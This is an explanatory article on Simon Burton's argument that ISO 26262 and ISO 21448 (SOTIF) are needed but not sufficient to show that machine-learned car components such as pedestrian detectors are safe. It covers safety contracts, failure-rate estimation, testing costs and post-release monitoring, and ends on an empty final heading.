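# Simon Burton on the limits of ISO 26262 and SOTIF for learned components in cars

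## What the two standards cover and where Burton says they stop

Simon Burton is a safety engineer who works on cars that rely on machine learning. He argues that their makers need both main international standards for the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but that following them does not by itself show that a trained model is safe. ISO 26262 covers systems that break or contain mistakes, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still cause danger. A model trained on data can cause harm in both ways.

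According to the University of York's *Our team* page, Burton took a PhD there in 2001 on the verification of safety-critical software, then spent about two decades in industry, including at DaimlerChrysler. He was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch, the German car parts supplier, according to Fraunhofer IKS, the Munich research institute whose leadership he joined in September 2020. He held York's Chair of Systems Safety by July 2024, according to the university's *Spotlight profile* (2024). He also convenes the working group on AI in road vehicles at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where he led the writing of ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). His argument about learned components predates these later posts and goes back to Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), *Making the Case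 for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*.

### How a pedestrian detector learns

A learned component is a part of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The usual example is a camera-based pedestrian detector. In supervised training, engineers collect many road images, and people draw a box around every pedestrian. A neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in an image and outputs its own boxes. The training program measures how far these are from the human-drawn boxes, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more images. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and test the detector on images not used in training.

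No one ever writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Labelled images take the place of the detailed specification that ordinary software would have. This widens what Burton calls the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they explicitly specify.

### ISO 26262: danger from faults

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and now in its 2018 edition, covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning systems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the definitions behind that phrase. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal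 moral concepts". A system malfunctions when it fails or behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The cause may be a random hardware fault, such as a broken wire, or a systematic one, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of the software.

Engineers who apply the standard begin with the "item", the vehicle function under study, and work out what could happen if it malfunctioned. They pair each hazard with the driving situations where it might occur and rate every pair on three scales.

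| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | no injuries | light to moderate | severe, survival probable | survival uncertain, or fatal | – |
| Exposure (E) | incredibly unlikely | very low probability | low | medium | high |
| Controllability (C) | controllable in general | simply controllable | normally controllable | difficult or impossible to control | – |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The highest ratings (S3, E4, C3) give ASIL D, and each step down on any one scale, short of zero, lowers the level by one. A possibly fatal hazard that no driver could control, but that can arise only in very rare conditions (S3, E1, C3), is therefore three levels lower, at ASIL A. Anything below A is labeled QM, for quality management, and needs only a company's normal quality controls.

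Suppose a car driving itself through a town does not brake for a person on the road because its detector has malfunctioned. The injury could be fatal and the situation is common. If nobody in the car is watching, nobody can intervene, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. With an attentive driver who could usually brake in time, the controllability rating might drop to C2 and the overall level to ASIL C. The controllability scale assumes there is a driver, and Koopman and Widen call its use for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic".

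For each hazardous event, the engineers then set a safety goal, in this case that no malfunction may stop the car from braking for pedestrians. The goal is given the same ASIL as the event. The engineers use the goal to derive a safety concept for the vehicle, then technical requirements, and finally requirements for individual hardware and software components. The same ASIL normally applies at every step, but engineers may lower it by splitting a requirement between redundant components that are sufficiently independent.

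At the bottom of the chain, ISO 26262 treats hardware and software differently. Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate how often a chip will fail. Because software does not wear out, the standard sets no numerical failure rate for it and instead prescribes development methods, which developers apply more rigorously as the ASIL rises. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 of them. A typical one is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it and looks for errors such as a division by zero or a pointer to the wrong place in memory. These methods are meant to leave few enough dangerous mistakes in the software.

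A memory fault in the detector's computer can change some of the stored weights, so that the detector wrongly reports an empty road even though the camera image is clear and the training was sound. ISO 26262 suits this case well. The engineers know which weights should be in memory, so they can use memory that detects and corrects errors, or run the calculation twice and compare the results, and they can make the car enter a safe state when the check fails.

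In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) leaves faults in the execution of a model to ISO 26262 and accepts that the standard's software methods may be suitable for the platforms on which a model is trained and run. But he writes that these methods are "not well suited" to preventing or detecting errors that come from the limits of what the model has learned, for instance because suitable training data was lacking or because the surroundings changed in a way nobody foresaw. This seems right, because a program that multiplies an image by a set of weights can be free of coding errors even when the weights are bad at finding pedestrians.

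This is deliberate. The scope of the standard's software part, ISO (2018), explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them. Koopman and Widen find that the whole approach relies on the same premise, that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including its risk-reduction measures.

### ISO 21448: danger without a fault

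On another evening, the memory is intact, the code runs as written, and the weights are the ones training produced. A woman crosses the road with the low sun behind her. Glare washes out her outline, and the detector does not report her.

According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a standard on cases like this one became clear while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. ISO published a first version of ISO 21448 in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and applies where a vehicle depends on complex sensors and processing to understand its situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned component that estimates a battery's state of charge, does not use ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

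ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which come in two forms. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range or, here, the detector's weakness in glare. A specification insufficiency is a requirement that is missing, incomplete or wrong. ISO's example is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Either form could cause the detector to miss the woman in the low sun. The engineers may have required detection against the sun and the model fell short, or they may not have thought to require it.

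An insufficiency does no harm until a specific condition of the driving scenario activates it and sets off a dangerous reaction. ISO calls this a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The weakness is in the system's perception, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a car. For the pedestrian detector, the trigger is low sun behind a person. The detector's output is then wrong, the car does not brake, and it hits the woman if she is in its path and nobody intervenes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that an object detector can miss an obstacle in a single camera frame without any danger, because the car can compensate by braking harder a moment later. Repeated misses as the car approaches can end in a collision.

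One could argue that a detector with a blind spot for backlit people has a systematic fault, and that ISO 26262 therefore covers it. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but answers that the measures against them are different. This practical answer is sufficient for a learned component, because calling the blind spot a fault would not make static analysis any better at finding it.

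As Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, SOTIF work starts with a specification of the system and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. Engineers then identify hazards, judge their severity, exposure and controllability much as under ISO 26262, and set acceptance criteria. Next they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to each hazard and estimate how likely these are. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the analysis. Once the risk is acceptable, they test the system in scenarios they know to be dangerous and search for dangerous scenarios they have not yet identified. After release, monitoring on the road feeds new findings back into the process.

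These steps rest on a division of all driving scenarios into four classes: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. The aim is to shrink the two unsafe classes. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from unknown to known, and mitigating it as moving it from unsafe to safe. The scene with the low sun is unknown and unsafe until a test drive at dusk reveals the detector's trouble with glare. The engineers can then add backlit pedestrians to the training data, put a radar beside the camera, or restrict the ODD so that the function is unavailable when the sun is low. Once they have shown that the remedy works, the scene counts as known and safe.

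Some unsafe scenarios will stay undiscovered, so developers need a rule for when to stop looking. An acceptance criterion states the level of risk that the system must not exceed. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that developers can check to argue that they have met the criterion, such as an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO leaves X and Y for developers to set. Burton reads the standard as requiring quantitative criteria, but ISO's definition also allows qualitative ones, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

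ISO 21448 covers machine learning, though not in much depth. The introduction mentions it, and a table that divides the causes of hazards among different standards assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the kind of model that most camera-based detectors use.

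### What remains to be argued

Both standards require developers to argue that the risk is acceptable. An assurance argument, or safety case, is a structured, reviewable argument from evidence and stated assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that, within its ODD, the car poses no unreasonable risk of hitting people it has failed to detect. One branch of the argument would deal with faults, citing evidence such as tests in which engineers deliberately corrupted the memory. Another would have to show that, without such faults, the model misses people rarely enough, assuming, for example, a clean lens and a maximum speed. A reviewer can then challenge any single step, for example by objecting that the test images contained too few children or that nobody checks the lens.

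Burton concentrates on the branch about the intact model. For this branch, he writes that the SOTIF approach "seems well suited" to arguing how a trained model performs over all the scenarios in its operating domain. But he also holds that no one can prove such a claim for every possible input. Engineers have to infer it from evidence, and the inference stays open to doubt. Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a "perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time."

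Burton says ISO 21448 leaves two problems unsolved. The first is that a failure rate measured in tests depends on how often each kind of situation occurs on real roads, which nobody knows exactly. The second is that someone has to define a failure before anyone can count failures, but the developers turned to machine learning because they could not fully specify the task. ISO/PAS 8800 is in part an attempt to address both problems. Koopman and Widen, who are outside Burton's circle, make a related criticism of ISO 21448. They write that the standard allows for gaps in the requirements but is based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before the car goes on the road.

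## Training data in place of a specification

In their 2017 paper on the safety case for machine learning, Burton and colleagues aimed their criticism of ISO 26262 mainly at Part 6, which covers software. Many of the methods in Part 6 are meant for finding mistakes in code, but a trained network's behavior depends on large matrices of learned weights.

Code coverage, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have run. If a braking program has a separate branch for wet roads and no test enters it, engineers can see the omission in the coverage figure. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park can bring coverage close to 100%. The engineers then know that the arithmetic runs, but not how the network handles people in low sun. Coding guidelines are no more useful for a network. A rule against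 using one variable name for two purposes makes a program easier to review, but a network's weights have no such names.

Because the training data stand in for the specification, any gap in the data is also a gap in the specification. Burton and colleagues expect the gaps to involve the most dangerous situations, such as a child suddenly appearing in the road, because these are rare in ordinary traffic and too risky to stage.

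Salay and Czarnecki, two researchers at the University of Waterloo, argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that training data cannot replace a specification, because it covers only its own examples. A specification such as "brake for anyone within 40 metres" also covers people whom nobody has photographed. They also estimate how much of Part 6 remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can interpret the model. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs.

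Burton's criticism is right about the code-based methods he names, but it does not extend to all of Part 6. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the 34 techniques that Part 6 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to learned components at all. The rest apply, some after adaptation. For example, engineers can test inputs at the edges of the permitted range regardless of how the component works, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights at random.

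### Amending the standard or arguing from first principles

Salay and colleagues would keep ISO 26262 and amend it in the five areas where they found that machine learning causes trouble.

| Area | Trouble with a learned component | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may trust the system too much, although nothing has malfunctioned | Widen the definition of a hazard to include such behaviour |
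| Faults | Faults can lie in the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's layout | Require fault-finding tools made for machine learning |
| Specification | A training set is always incomplete | Accept partial specifications where complete ones are impossible, and set requirements for the data |
| Architecture | One network could do everything from camera to steering, leaving no stable parts to assess | Allow learning only inside individual components |
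| Techniques | Many assume code in a language such as C | State the purpose of each technique instead of its details |

In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues want developers to build a safety case that argues from "first principles" that the driving function is safe in all conditions that meet the developers' assumptions about where it will operate. Compliance with a standard would be only one part of that argument. An amended standard would let a developer rely mostly on showing that the team had followed the prescribed methods, whereas Burton's approach also requires the developer to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim of safety.

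Burton's approach asks more of developers and assessors, as his own work acknowledges. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) says that because existing standards list no accepted methods for evaluating a learned component, any safety case for one will raise questions about how strong its argument is and whether its evidence is relevant. An amended standard would give both groups a common list of methods, but writing it requires knowing which methods work. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) still found no industry consensus on that. Burton's approach was therefore the more realistic starting point.

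The two positions also overlap. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case. Burton expected the first learned components to have narrow, well-specified tasks, because the requirement for a network that drives the whole car could hardly be more precise than "avoid collisions". Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a system can use to discard false detections.

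### The semantic gap

Under either approach, someone still has to say what the detector should do, and the semantic gap between intention and specification makes that hard. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton and colleagues give three causes of the gap:

- **The surroundings are complex and unpredictable.** Nobody can fully describe a city street, and the description would soon be out of date, as new kinds of vehicle appear and people change their behaviour around automated cars.
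- **The system is complex and unpredictable too.** It has to combine sensors with different weaknesses and predict what other road users intend.
- **People hand over more decisions to the system.** Human drivers use legal and ethical judgement that car makers never had to write down. With no driver as a backup, the specification has to cover what the car should do even when it cannot reach a completely safe state.

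Salay and colleagues suspect that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people grasp such categories partly through examples and not only through rules. No rule about single pixels would identify a pedestrian, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of an image's pixel values.

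Engineers can train a network on examples of pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian is. Burton and colleagues argue that there is still "no free lunch", because the difficulty of writing the specification becomes the difficulty of showing that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. In their example, a network gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and a 67% probability of being a road sign. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

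Anyone looking at the two frames can see that the second answer is wrong. But to judge whether the detector is good enough for the road, engineers need a criterion that also covers frames they have never seen, which is the kind of specification they had hoped to avoid writing. For instance, they have to decide whether one such error matters if the detector gets the next frame right.

One way to narrow the gap is to limit the situations the car must handle. Burton and colleagues describe systems that drive only on certain stretches of motorway in limited weather, without overtaking, or only in mapped parts of a city. These limits make the car less useful. Developers can also confine machine learning to narrow tasks and check its output against other sensors, but this requires more components and raises the cost.

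Burton still regards the problem as open. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the gaps that developers must close before AI-based systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They conclude that a combination of extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" towards reducing these gaps. They assess the gaps against the "4+1" principles for software safety. Developers should define requirements that address the software's part in each hazard, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down, show that the software satisfies them, and find and control any hazardous behaviour that the software adds. The "+1" is that confidence in meeting these four principles should be in proportion to the risk.

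Developers of a pedestrian detector have trouble with the first item on that list because they cannot fully define what the detector should recognise. They can also lose some of the intent when they turn "do not hit people" into a target for missed detections.

### The safety contract

Burton's remedy is a requirement in two parts, which he calls a safety contract. The ideal requirement would be that the model M gives the same output as a complete specification T for every input i, or M(i) = T(i). Since nobody can write T for every possible image, Burton and colleagues replace it in their 2019 paper with a weaker condition:

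∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i in the set I of possible inputs, if the assumptions A hold, the model's output must meet the guarantees G. If the assumptions do not hold, the contract places no requirement on the output. The guarantees refer to both the input and the output, because whether a box is in the right place depends on where the person is. They can also allow a tolerance, so that a box a few centimetres off still passes.

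"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial to serve as a guarantee, as Burton points out. His papers add the distance and the degree of occlusion at which the detector must still work, the permitted error in position, the rate of misses, and the number of consecutive misses that the car can tolerate. With numbers chosen only for illustration, the contract might look like this:

| Assumptions | Guarantees |
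|---|---|
| The car drives at no more than 50 km/h on a dry road | The detector reports people up to 40 m ahead |
| The lens is clean and the camera takes 20 images a second | The reported position is at most 20 cm off to either side |
| At least half of the person is visible | The detector misses a person in at most 1% of images |
| The car starts to brake within half a second of a detection | It never misses the same person in more than 27 images in a row |

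The limit of 27 follows from the other numbers. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. It travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and, if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, about 14 more before it stops. That leaves 19 of the 40 metres. The car covers 0.69 metres between images, so the detector can miss a person standing in the car's path about 27 times in a row and it can still stop in time. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the limit falls to about seven, so a guarantee about the detector can depend on an assumption about the tyres.

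The miss rate alone is not enough, so a limit on consecutive misses is also needed. If a detector's only misses were a run of 28 consecutive images in every 2,800, it would meet the 1% target but could still cause a fatal collision. In both guarantees, i must stand for a sequence of images, since a single image has no miss rate.

An experiment in the 2019 paper suggests that even a careful guarantee can be too coarse. Burton and colleagues trained a small network on street scenes and tested it on 383 images from Munich, masking the lower half of each pedestrian it had detected. They looked at ten of the network's internal feature maps, which respond to particular patterns in an image. These maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the whole person was visible, and in 5% to 25% when the lower half was masked. The experiment did not measure whether the network missed pedestrians. But the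 network may respond differently to a hidden head than to hidden legs, and a requirement to detect people who are "half hidden" does not distinguish between the two.

### Deriving the numbers

A real contract needs numbers that engineers can justify. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, including Burton, tried to derive such numbers for a simpler task. Their car drives along a US highway at a constant 31 metres a second, and a learned component finds the lane markings in the camera image so that the car can stay in the middle of its lane.

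They began with the whole vehicle, which must stay within the safe drivable area with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From the widths of the car and the lane, among other things, they worked out that the estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row. If the markings disappear from view, the system may extrapolate from earlier ones for no more than 0.94 seconds. They then turned these limits into targets for the model:

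- an accuracy of at least 0.889;
- a recall, the share of real markings that the model finds, above 0.910;
- a precision, the share of its detections that are real markings, above 0.995.

The case study also showed that a conventional requirements template does not suit learned components. The template produces sentences such as "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector SHALL output the detected lane positions", and has no field for how often the detector may be wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues added fields for the measure, its threshold, the number of inputs it applies to, the permitted probability of failure and the required confidence.

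A developer can now trace an accuracy target back to the danger of leaving the lane, which is progress, but the numbers are less convincing. To allow for errors that persist from one image to the next, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate a required accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and validation results, although this permits about four times as many errors. They also require the mean squared error of the detected positions to be below 0.66 metres. A squared error is in square metres, and a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the intended limit. The study does not test a model against these requirements, and it leaves the requirements for the training data and the treatment of confidence to later work.

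### Who checks the contract?

Even if a model fulfils its contract, the car can still hit someone, because the contract may be wrong. The example above contains no guarantee about a child mostly hidden behind a parked van, and it doesn't specify whether a person lying in the road counts as a pedestrian.

Burton recognises this. The 2019 paper leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole system to show that the assumptions are valid and that the guarantees are enough to keep the system safe. In 2022 Burton wrote that "an essential part" of safety assurance is to argue that the requirements have no significant specification insufficiencies, but he did not work out how to do this. The contract therefore leaves the semantic gap open and moves much of the problem from the people who train the model to the people who design the car.

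Writing an assumption down is still an improvement, because a reviewer can object to a written assumption that half the person is visible, whereas hardly anyone could discover the same limitation by looking through a million training images. Engineers can also express doubt about a contract formally. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Burton and Zacchi, 2024) does this with subjective logic, which records how much is unknown as well as how likely something is. Engineers still can't assign a degree of doubt to a condition they never thought of.

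Shahbeigi and colleagues offer a partial answer. They start from one set of driving conditions, such as sunshine, and add others, such as rain, until the sets cover everything in the ODD that is relevant to the detector. They also record what they leave out, such as air temperature, so that others can check the omission. The method still depends on experts to know what is relevant, and Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that new factors may emerge.

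Listing everything that might affect a learned component's output is hard even when the component is simple. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues worked with the car maker Porsche to examine a component that uses microphones in the wheel housings to judge whether the road is dry. It gives only two answers, and the only dangerous mistake is reporting a dry road when it is not. The team listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the sound's path that might affect the result, but there were too many combinations to test. Experts cut the list down, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres, and the team used drives on real roads to look for anything the list did not explain. They still could not be certain that it was complete. A list of everything that can change how a pedestrian looks to a camera would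 be far longer.

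## Triggering conditions and failure rates: how far SOTIF reaches

A safety contract sets out what a pedestrian detector must do, and engineers then have to establish how often the detector does it. Burton uses ISO 21448 for this, though he came to the standard gradually. In his papers from 2017 to 2020, he found that its drafts focused on driver assistance, where a person watches the road and can take over. In 2022 he judged its approach well suited to trained models. In 2023 he published a list of what it lacked, and in a paper for the 2026 symposium he and his colleagues were still analysing why safety arguments for AI remain uncertain.

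SOTIF's early focus was driver assistance, where an attentive driver makes the standard much easier to apply. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping system. A simple limit on steering force rules out violent swerves that no driver could correct. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can usually steer back, so a manufacturer might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours and confirm that rate in road tests. The tolerable rate is far lower when nobody is ready to steer back.

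ISO 21448 suits trained models because it separates a weakness from the event that exposes it. If the training images included few backlit people, the detector has a weakness once training ends, but the car may drive for months before it meets a backlit person the detector misses. Burton adapts a chain of causes from research on dependable computing, in which a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure. In his version, the gap in the training data causes an insufficiency in the model, and a triggering condition turns the insufficiency into a wrong output. This becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a comparison with radar data, does not compensate for it.

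### The acceptance condition

Since nobody can prove that a model fulfils its safety contract on every input, Burton states a weaker condition for calling the model acceptably safe. Take all the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weight each by how often it occurs in the ODD, and calculate the share on which the model meets its guarantees. That share must reach the acceptance criterion, AC:

(Σ P(i) over all i with A(i) and G(i, M(i))) / (Σ P(i) over all i with A(i)) ≥ AC

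P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the ODD. AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the model meets its guarantees, so a developer who tolerates failure on 0.2% of inputs sets AC at 99.8%.

Burton writes that the distribution P(i) "can never be perfectly characterized" for a system as complex as autonomous driving. In practice, developers use a measured failure rate, the fraction of test inputs that failed. This treats every test input as equally likely to occur on the road.

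An invented example shows how misleading the measured rate can be:

| Conditions | Detector fails on | Share of tests | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% of inputs | 99% | 95% |
| Fog | 5% of inputs | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.149%** | **0.345%** |

With a limit of 0.2%, this detector passes its tests and then fails on the road 2.3 times as often as measured. The engineers measured both failure rates correctly and were wrong only about how common fog is.

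If they learn the true share of fog, they can reweight the results, but the failure rate in fog may still be too uncertain. In a test of 10,000 images, only 100 are foggy, and the detector fails on five of them. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in fog is then about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the failure rate in clear weather is known exactly, the overall rate on the road could be from 0.18% to 0.66%, so the test cannot show whether the detector meets the limit.

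More foggy images would narrow that range. Burton asks for test inputs that represent the ODD and can also expose failures, but these aims conflict. A representative sample contains little fog. If engineers add much more, the sample exaggerates the overall failure rate unless they reweight it, and to do that they again need the distribution.

Fog is an easy case, because engineers know that it matters and weather services record it. The 2023 paper *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites the economist Sheila Dow, who holds that measuring a probability requires knowing the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. The paper treats missing knowledge of that structure as a deeper kind of uncertainty, which a wider confidence interval does not express. Nobody has the full list of outcomes for a city street. Burton's condition therefore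 clearly defines "safe enough", but developers can only estimate whether they have met it.

Engineers can improve the estimate by building causal models of the driving environment, as Zou and colleagues proposed in 2026. A causal model represents both what causes a condition and how often it has occurred. Fog, for example, depends on season, time of day and terrain, so engineers could in principle estimate how much of the driving on a road takes place in fog, even if no test car has been there. Such a model would still omit any cause its builders had not thought of.

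### What testing alone would cost

Testing on ordinary roads, where clear and foggy conditions occur in their natural proportions, might avoid the problem, but it would require driving very long distances. If the acceptance criterion is an average of at least 3.85 million km between collisions, test cars would have to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that they meet it.

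The factor of about three limits the chance that an inadequate car passes by luck. If collisions happen at random, on average once every D km, the probability of driving x km without one is e^(−x/D). For 95% confidence, a car that falls just short of the criterion must have at most a 5% chance of passing, so x/D must be at least ln 20, or about 3.

A hundred test cars that each cover 50,000 km a year would need two years and four months to drive the required 11.6 million km. A single collision in that time would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million km. Even if the cars were ten times as safe as the criterion demands, the chance of a collision within the first 11.6 million km would be about one in four.

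Each software update raises the question again, because the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old version. Retraining a detector on foggy images changes its weights, and the new weights may be better in fog but worse at dusk. Developers can reuse the old evidence only if they can argue that the change does not affect it. If they release an update every three months, the hundred cars cover only 1.25 million km with each version.

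Werling and colleagues call it the "Approval Trap" when a company builds the whole car first and then tries to measure its failure rate through road tests alone. They describe how BMW avoided the trap with its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. BMW designed the system with redundant parts, measured how often they fail, and calculated the risk for the whole car from these measurements.

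In their simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, all look for pedestrians. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. If the sensors fail independently of one another, the probability that at least two miss the same person is:

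p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one encounter in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

Most of this saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, dense fog makes both the camera and the lidar miss the pedestrian. Those cases alone would make the system fail about nine times as often as calculated, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and examine failures common to several sensors in their full framework. The 1,000 encounters must also be representative, but the distribution they should represent is unknown.

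The framework therefore addresses the cost of testing well, but only partly addresses Burton's problem with P(i). It supported the regulatory approval of a real product, although one limited to slow traffic on motorways. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism. For cars without an attentive driver, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for components, but they find the standard vague on how to do so.

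### What Burton and McDermid find missing

Burton and John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, make three complaints about ISO 21448 in *Closing the gaps* (2023), which the university published.

One complaint is that the standard requires developers to argue that few enough unknown triggering conditions remain, but gives no guidance on setting the numerical limit. Some unknown conditions will always remain in a complex system. Glare in a camera is easy to foresee, but predicting every combination of the surroundings and the car's own state is much harder, such as low sun on a wet road while the camera is still adjusting after a tunnel.

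Burton and McDermid would supplement accident rates with a set of risk indicators that developers can predict during design and then observe on the road. Because driving conditions vary, they want the industry to agree on separate criteria for different scenarios. The starting values could come from a similar or less automated system, following a French principle that a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. This is more practical than asking each developer to invent a number, but it requires a fair comparison. The obvious comparison for a driverless car is with human drivers, but Koopman and Widen point out that a comparable baseline for the two is hard to establish.

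Their second complaint is about resilience. A robust system copes with events that its designers foresaw, while a resilient one can also absorb events that nobody foresaw. ISO 21448 aims to make unknown triggering conditions rare, but Burton and McDermid object that it does not address how a car should survive meeting one. The standard does require developers to learn from experience on the road, so a dangerous condition need not stay unknown for long, but those lessons come too late for anyone harmed when a car first meets it.

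To make cars more resilient, Burton and McDermid consider adding a "managing system" that monitors the driving system and its surroundings and restricts the car when the risk rises. But they point out that if engineers could specify when the managing system should intervene, they could have built the driving system to handle those situations. The second system helps only if it works from a fundamentally different model and can notice things that the first cannot. They suggest using machine learning to build such a model, but a learned supervisor would need its own safety argument. They concede that escaping the semantic gap this way will be hard.

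The remaining criticism, that the standard covers only technical limitations, is slightly too strong because, as Burton and McDermid acknowledge, ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by people. They are concerned with accidents that arise from interactions, for example when a driver and an automated system interpret the road differently and take conflicting actions. They are also concerned with bad decisions by companies and regulators. In the University of York's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems*, an announcement of the paper, Burton said that "technical measures alone are not enough" to understand such complex systems.

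Burton and McDermid would have regulators consider, before a car goes on sale, how hard its task is to specify and test. Warning a driver about speed limits is much easier to assure than recognising pedestrians in a city. Where no suitable standard exists, a regulator could restrict the car to conditions that existing standards cover, or ask the manufacturer to argue that other measures make it equally safe. If the manufacturer cannot make that argument, they propose that the regulator prohibit the system.

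### Monitoring cars after release

Burton and McDermid rely heavily on checks after cars are sold to deal with unknown triggering conditions. Under "continuous assurance", the manufacturer keeps checking whether its safety argument still holds. If the argument assumes that fog makes up 1% of driving, cars on the road can record how often they encounter fog, and a figure of 5% would prompt a review. Burton and McDermid also want companies to track how often people have to intervene and how often the model receives inputs unlike its training data. After a review, the company might run more tests, change the system or restrict the ODD.

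Burton and McDermid mention a European target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, which would take about 30 million event-free hours to demonstrate by testing alone. They also discuss a British proposal in which a regulator would compare data from cars in use with such a target. If one manufacturer's cars did worse than the target, the regulator would work with that company. If every make had the same problem, the likelier cause would be a gap in the technical specifications, and the regulator would try to have them updated.

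Burton has continued to develop this approach, writing with Erz and Sax in 2025 about operational safety and field monitoring. The approach deals directly with the unknown distribution, because a large fleet can measure how common fog is far better than a test programme can. But accidents and near misses reveal a danger only after it has appeared. Burton and McDermid would prefer indicators that warn of danger beforehand, and they accept that finding these needs more research. When they wrote their paper, they knew of no public data on such monitoring in the car industry. A detector that misses a person may also leave no record of the miss, unless another sensor or a human notices it.

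### A wider definition of safety

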